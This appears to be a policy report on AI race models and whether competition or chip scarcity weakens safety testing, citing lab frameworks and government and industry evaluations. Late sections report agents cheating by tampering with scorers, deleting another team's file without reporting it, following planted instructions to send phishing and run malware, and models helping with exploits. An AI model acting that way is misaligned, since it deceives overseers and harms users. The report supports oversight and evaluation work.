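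*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that restricting resources can backfire. In its model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at a wide range of tasks, divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they have enough for both speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources increase the danger. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

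### Raising the price for one side

Export controls work partly like a price rise for one side, because Chinese buyers pay extra for smuggled chips.

Jensen and colleagues don't discuss export controls, but one of their charts shows a similar situation, in which one developer's compute price stays fixed while the other's varies. Unless θ is low, safety is highest when the second developer's compute is almost free, falls as its price rises, and then improves again at higher prices. Raising only one developer's price can therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on the starting price and the size of the safety tax.

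The chart doesn't cover a complete ban, because the developers in this model can't leave the race. They differ only in the price they pay, while real Chinese and American developers differ in many other ways. Jensen and colleagues checked their results by computing many examples but didn't prove them in general.

Their results on subsidies suggest what might happen when developers differ. They find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as one wants, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. But they assume that performance is useful only for winning, whereas a real company with no serious rivals could still earn more by releasing a better model sooner.

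The effect of smaller subsidies again depends on the safety tax. If the tax is high, halving the price of compute for the more productive developer is safer than halving it for the weaker one, because a close race would push both to skimp on safety. If it is very high, the safest choice is to subsidise nobody. This gives some support for using export controls rather than subsidies, since controls can widen a lead without making compute cheaper for anyone, though Jensen and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

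Helping the more careful developer doesn't always make a race safer. When only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising a developer that believes safety is hard to achieve reduces the danger if its rival is much less worried. If they differ only a little, the subsidy can increase the danger by pushing the rival to cut corners. So even if American developers are more careful than Chinese ones, an American advantage in compute wouldn't necessarily make the race safer.

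### When a lead or safer technology doesn't lower risk

In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example, a bigger lead always makes the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a smaller lead can be safer. In its model, countries can deploy a risky technology early or wait until they understand it better. A country waits if it is far behind or only moderately hostile to the leader. A country that is very hostile and not far behind is willing to deploy early, because cutting corners gives it a chance to win. If it catches up, the risk falls because it no longer needs to cut corners to compete.

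Under those conditions, the most dangerous policy is one that keeps a capable rival slightly behind. We can't tell from the model whether extending China's lag from about eight months to a year would make Chinese developers give up or take more risks.

Making the technology safer can also fail to reduce the risk of a disaster. Suppose the most powerful version of a system has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, so both countries use a weaker version with a 5% chance. Researchers then reduce the risk of the powerful version to 15%, and both countries switch to it, which triples the risk they face. Once countries are using the most powerful version, further safety improvements do reduce the risk.

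The leading country could also share some of its discoveries with the country behind it if that country gives up another kind of technology. Stafford and Trager (2022) study this deal in *The IAEA Solution* and find that, when the rewards for winning are high, it works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) contains the closest formal version of the argument that a lead gives a firm time for safety. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and a disaster can happen only when the best AI model is ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is great enough, the leader advances to a chosen point and then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. If the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels of danger, either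 outcome is possible. A lead alone is therefore not enough to make a firm pause, which is consistent with the earlier doubts about who would make the leader slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information because the teams in their model choose their level of safety only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other over time, so each has a reason to stay restrained if its rival would notice it cheating.

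In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leading country's lead lasts longer, giving it more time to respond, if its rival depends heavily on ideas spreading from abroad. This suggests protecting methods and model weights could matter as much as controlling chips.

### Races between companies in the same country

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between companies with no foreign rivals at all. It covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gains by arriving first but bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. Gan calculates these results:

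| Situation | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies race | 15 months | 81% |
| Companies follow a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Companies follow a common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also sets the value of a head start so that three companies put half their compute into research on more capable models, so the model isn't evidence that companies really race this hard. It also omits their revenue from customers, and so understates the cost of a very long delay.

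Still, in the model, domestic competition alone could cause a dangerous race, whatever happens to China's chips. The model also suggests that requiring every company to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25% would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54%, because companies would respond by putting more compute into capability research as well. Companies would slow down much more if they all published their capability findings immediately, since none could get ahead, but foreign rivals could then use the findings too.

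*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead a company to release a model too early, to gain an advantage, or too late, because it waits to learn from a rival's mistakes.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models have no regulator that tests AI before release. Adding one to the earlier example shows why a lead over China and a US safety law might work better together. Suppose two American companies each have a capability of 0.9, a Chinese company has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. Without a law, the American companies compete with each other by cutting safety until it reaches zero. A US law could require a safety level of 0.6 without giving the Chinese company a reason to overtake them, which would reduce the chance of disaster from 100% to 40%. If chip controls lowered the Chinese company's capability to 0.5, the law could require 0.8,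 and the chance would fall to 20%. Chip controls without the law would leave the chance at 100%, because the two American companies would still be level with each other.

The models also mostly leave out theft. If a spy reduced the gap in the two-team example from 0.3 to 0.1, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. A leader that spent more on security might keep its lead longer, but few models include that choice.

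Another omission is safety work that makes the product better. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that countries will reduce safety to a minimum, but only if alignment work slows capability growth. Jensen and colleagues allow for the opposite with a negative θ, and point out that few people would buy an unsafe self-driving car. Customers also want AI agents that follow instructions, so some safety work probably pays for itself. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is less likely to pay for itself, because ordinary customers don't notice the result.

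Finally, many models simplify who is racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, assumes a fixed rate of progress in safety research and two identical players, so it can't show what happens when one side has far more chips.

### Which assumptions favour denial or sharing

In the table, "sharing" means selling chips to a rival or giving it technical knowledge.

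| Assumption | What it favours | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| The leader becomes more careful as the runner-up falls behind | Denial, if the runner-up is the one losing chips | Benchmarks can measure the gap, but not its effect on caution |
| Performance grows faster with compute than safety does | Denial | Partly, by testing how each improves with compute |
| Safety grows at least as fast as performance | Sharing | Partly, with the same tests |
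| The rival is too far behind to win by gambling | Denial | The lag can be measured, but not the point at which a rival gives up |
| The rival is hostile and close enough to gamble | Sharing, or denial strict enough to put it out of the race | The lag can be measured, but hostility only roughly |
| Controls increase hostility by a larger proportion than they widen the gap | Sharing | Only roughly |
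| The loser can also cause a disaster | Sharing safety methods | Partly, from incidents and tests of its models |
| A small lead is enough to win | Denial that creates a wide gap | Probably not until the race is over |

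## Whether rivalry and scarce compute weaken safety testing in practice

Competition has probably shortened safety testing at OpenAI, and several American developers have made some of their safety promises depend on what rivals do. There is much less evidence that scarce compute weakens testing. Chinese developers publish less about safety than the leading American ones, but none has publicly said that it did less red-teaming because it lacked chips. The tests take so little compute that other causes are more likely.

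### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. Its sources were eight people who were OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that they also said testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers now sometimes have less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4.

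The sources also complained about what OpenAI tested. Some tests used checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model that is still in training. If the developer then trains the model further, the released version may have abilities or flaws that no tester saw. Another complaint was about fine-tuning, in which testers give a model extra training on a dangerous subject to see how much harm it could do if misused. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's safety report on its o3-mini model included a fine-tuning result only for the older GPT-4o.

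OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Part of this reply is convincing. A program can put thousands of test questions to a model overnight, and a small update needs less testing than GPT-4 did, when OpenAI was still working out what to test. But automation does little to speed up slower work, such as having a biologist check whether a recipe would succeed. The complaint also has some support from outside OpenAI. METR, an independent evaluator, wrote that it had tested the company's o3 model in a relatively short time and with simple tools.

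None of this proves that rivalry was the reason. The best evidence for that comes from the earlier release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives wanted to launch ahead of Google, and that safety staff had nine days for testing and worked 20-hour days. The Journal's sources said a further analysis after the release found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

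Developers have a strong incentive to hurry. At the current growth in training compute, a model held back six months for testing will compete with new models trained with 2.2 times as much compute. If the delay is one week, the difference is only about 3%.

More testing time doesn't help if the company ignores the results, though. Two weeks after the Financial Times story, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The company later said that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but it released the update anyway because automated tests and trials with users looked good.

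### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI also revised its safety framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The new version allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

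Other developers have similar provisions. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework says the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Meta's test is whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a danger already available elsewhere counts for less.

Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model that can help a novice make a nerve agent. An American developer with an equally dangerous model could then argue that releasing it adds little risk, because anyone can already download the Chinese one. This may be true of a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

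### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic made the largest change of this kind in February 2026. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and doesn't commit the company to following the industry recommendations if other companies don't.

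The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives rivalry as the reason for changing the policy. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, those others would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it made the change in anticipation.

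Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the revision. It had expected clear danger thresholds that would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its models fell into a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, for example, they passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that it was high. The US government had meanwhile come to favour competitiveness over safety rules. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers isn't currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

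The old promise was also weaker than it sounded. From October 2024 the policy had a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. The 2026 version replaces this exception with commitments that depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
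| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost or less | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" here means a model can automate AI research or speed it up dramatically. The table has no row for a careless competitor level with Anthropic, which is the case of most concern in race models. In its policy, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations.

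The policy in the first row is close to Amodei's argument that a lead gives a company time for safety. But the policy requires a lead over every competitor, including OpenAI and Google, so chip controls on China could remove at most one of the obstacles to meeting that condition.

The revision does add some checks. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve if the company justifies going ahead mainly by the risks other developers already create. The company must also publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months.

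In October 2024, Anthropic had already dropped a more specific commitment to use 1% of compute for elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model during tests. For the run in the worked example, 1% is 10^25 operations, which is about a day's use of the whole cluster and 250 times as much as the ten-billion-token test described earlier. Anthropic said that such specific methods can go out of date and replaced this one with a general duty to match what attackers would probably try. It also raised the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often rather than well.

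### Releases that developers delayed or restricted

Rivalry doesn't always cut safety testing short. In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years, saying that the company needed more time for safety tests and couldn't take the weights back once they were out. Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K2 model the same day, but OpenAI still waited until August. It used some of that time to train the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker could do with it.

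Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a more important example, because it kept an unusually capable model from most paying customers. This is roughly what people who think a lead allows more caution would predict, since Anthropic's model was ahead in hacking ability. But Anthropic's closest competitors were American, so the case is weak evidence of what chip controls contribute.

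Developers can also restrict how their own staff use a model. OpenAI says it restored limited internal access to a model that had pursued misaligned actions after adding a monitoring system. It tested the monitor by replaying earlier tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. This is a real precaution, though OpenAI also benefits directly if its agents don't damage its systems.

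### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese developers have made safety promises too. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed voluntary commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models and be more open about their safety measures. Earlier that year, at the Seoul summit, Zhipu (now Z.ai) had joined American companies in promising to publish a safety framework.

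They have published much less than these promises suggest. METR counted 12 companies with published frontier safety frameworks by the end of 2025, and none was Chinese. Anthropic's figure, that three Chinese labs out of 13 had published any safety results, also dates from 2025. Companies may run tests they never publish, so these counts measure openness better than they measure testing.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote the most detailed Chinese safety framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that surveys Chinese work on AI safety. Published in July 2025, the framework sets "yellow lines" that call for stronger safeguards and "red lines" that a model should never cross. In an accompanying study, the laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. No model crossed a red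 line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The study shows that Chinese researchers can run such tests, but the framework doesn't bind Alibaba or DeepSeek.

DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 model in Nature in September 2025, eight months after releasing the weights. Peer reviewers had asked for more information, including on safety. DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate, comparable to GPT-4o's. It rated safety as better when its online service filtered requests and answers. People who download R1 get the model without that filter.

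The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has experts grade companies on their safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba a D-minus. Meta and xAI also got a D, although both had far more compute than any Chinese startup. The index may underrate Chinese companies because it relies heavily on published information and rewards voluntary disclosure, which is more common in the United States, but this wouldn't explain the low grades of Meta and xAI.

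### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's evaluation centre, has tested Chinese models directly, so its results don't depend on what their developers publish. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. The same department includes the bureau that writes the chip rules. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents the 2025 test results partly as a matter of national security. The department therefore has an interest in finding Chinese models inferior, though anyone can download these models and repeat the tests.

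CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Besides the jailbreak test that Anthropic cites, it tested agents by planting hostile instructions in material they read while working. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malicious software.

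Later results are more varied:

| Model and developer | Tested by | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot), November 2025 | CAISI | Most capable Chinese model at its release; also tested for censorship |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | CAISI | US frontier tends to lead by about eight months |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai), June 2026 | CAISI | "Mixed" on safeguards and security; hacking ability similar to that of an American model four months older |
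| Kimi K3 (Moonshot), 2026 | CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Safeguards didn't block offensive hacking |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) counts most against the idea that Chinese models are all equally unsafe, because GLM-5.2's mixed result was better than DeepSeek's in 2025. However, the tests differ too much to show a trend. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped testers write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, without refusing. It was much less capable at this work than the best American models. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, after testers had given it initial access to a deliberately vulnerable system. Moonshot later released the model's weights.

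These tests measure how a model behaves, so they can't show whether the developer failed to test for a weakness, found it and released the model anyway, or considered it unimportant.

### How much of this scarcity can explain

No public statement from a Chinese developer says that it cut red-teaming because it needed the chips elsewhere, and no public figures show that safety work's share of compute at a Chinese developer fell as chips became scarcer. Either would be direct evidence that scarce compute weakens safety testing. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026) describes Chinese companies responding to the shortage with more efficient model designs, less precise arithmetic and distillation.

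The small amount of compute that red-teaming needs is also evidence against scarcity as the main cause. DeepSeek's V3 model uses 37 billion weights for each token. Generating ten billion tokens for red-teaming would take 7.4 × 10^20 operations, or about 1/4,500 of the model's training compute. A server with eight H100s could do this in under three days at the speed assumed in the worked example. Chips usually run much less efficiently when generating text, but even at a tenth of that speed the server would need only four weeks.

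Chinese developers already run large numbers of tests when the law requires them. A 2024 standard for China's content rules calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and says a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Most of the risks listed in the standard concern politics, discrimination and legal rights, not pathogens or cyberattacks. Companies that can test for forbidden political content could use the same machines to test whether a model gives help with nerve agents, but they would need different experts to judge the answers.

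Writing a safety framework takes almost no compute. Cohere, a Canadian developer, and Magic, a small American one, have published frameworks with much less compute than Alibaba has. Alibaba got a lower grade than DeepSeek and Z.ai in the December 2025 index.

Scarce compute could matter more for safeguards that run all the time. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content, added about 24% to the compute needed for inference. A company already turning customers away for lack of chips would have even less capacity to serve them. Anthropic has since reported reducing the overhead to about 1%, so a developer that copied the newer method would have much less reason to skip such safeguards for lack of compute.

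Safety research needs more compute than red-teaming and is more exposed to competition for it. The clearest example is OpenAI, which in 2023 promised 20% of the compute it had secured so far to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Fortune reported the following year that the team never got it and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI had more chips than almost anyone, so the team's shortage had more to do with the company's priorities than with its total supply. Scarce chips could well make the same conflict worse at a Chinese company, but nobody has published the figures that would show this.

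Several other differences between the two countries could explain weak safeguards:

- **Open weights.** A developer has less reason to pay for filters and refusals if users can remove them. But publishing weights doesn't prevent testing beforehand, as OpenAI showed in 2025. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, predicts that China's most powerful models are unlikely to stay freely downloadable. If so, comparing their safeguards before and after would show how much open weights matter.
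- **Money.** Chan reports that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. He also says that open weights bring in less direct revenue. A startup with little money may hire another engineer before it hires a biologist.
- **Staff.** DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it released R1. A company of that size can rent or buy testing machines more easily than it can find specialists in pathogens, cyberattacks and deceptive AI.

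Export controls also reduce revenue, so they could reduce safety work indirectly even if red-teaming itself needs few chips. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing the safety results that Moonshot publishes before and after it loses access to chips abroad under the November 2026 rule on renting. Moonshot already publishes little, though, so a drop would be hard to see. Figures on staff and compute for safety would be more useful, but no Chinese developer publishes them.

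### American developers differ widely too

Not all the American companies with the largest clusters have well-behaved models, which suggests that plenty of compute isn't enough to make developers careful. The evidence comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

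| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, the largest site by compute, and its model Grok cheated in half of its runs. Google's three models cheated in 8% to almost 63% of their runs, so a company's total supply of chips can't explain the differences between them.

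InternetUA also reports that open models from Z.ai, Moonshot and Nvidia were among the worst. In a Gray Swan red-teaming contest in November 2026, an Nvidia model was the easiest of 24 to break. Attackers succeeded in 11.4% of attempts on it, compared with 0.3% on the most resistant model, from OpenAI. Nvidia designs the chips that other developers are short of, so these results suggest that a lack of chips isn't the only reason open models do worse on these tests.

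The gaps in protection against misuse are smaller but still important. Jailbreaks meant to get help with chemical weapons worked in 1.4% of attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 49 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon.

Like CAISI, Gray Swan tests what models do, so a low score doesn't prove that a developer spent little on testing. A model may cheat more because of how its developer trained it, or because it is a cheaper model that gets less attention. Gray Swan also works with AI companies and credits Meta on the cheating benchmark, so it isn't fully independent of the industry. Still, its results make it hard to attribute weak safeguards in China to a shortage of chips without explaining similar weaknesses at companies that have plenty.

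### What outside evaluators need

Outside evaluators also need compute, though much less than developers do. To test DeepSeek V4, CAISI ran it on rented H200 and B200 chips. It allowed agents up to a million tokens on two of its benchmarks, with some kinds of token counted more heavily. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's own benchmark results to check that its setup wasn't lowering the model's performance by mistake.

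For a model the size of DeepSeek V3, producing a million tokens takes about three minutes of an H100's useful work. Memory is the harder requirement, because the model's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. An evaluator needs at least five H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, to load them. One server can hold a single copy, but testing many agents at once takes more. Fine-tuning a model to find its worst abilities takes even more, and a university or small nonprofit may not be able to afford it.

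With closed models, the developer supplies the compute and decides what evaluators can see. Evaluators may need a version without refusals, access to the model's written reasoning, and enough free use to run long tasks many times. A developer short of chips could ration this access, but one with plenty can also refuse it or grant it for only a few days, as the Financial Times' sources described.

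Anthropic promises outside review of its risk reports only in some cases, mainly when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. Reviewers, who can't have a financial stake in the company, then see an almost complete version and have 30 days to comment. The policy doesn't guarantee that the review will finish before Anthropic releases a model. Reading a report also doesn't replace testing the model.

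Evaluators can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, but their results may come too late. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights. That was quick, but if CAISI had found a serious danger, nobody could have recalled the copies already downloaded.

Some tests are slow however many chips the evaluator has. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to test whether its models help people do dangerous biology, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities. Better methods could make these trials more reliable, but the time cells take to grow would still limit how quickly they can finish.
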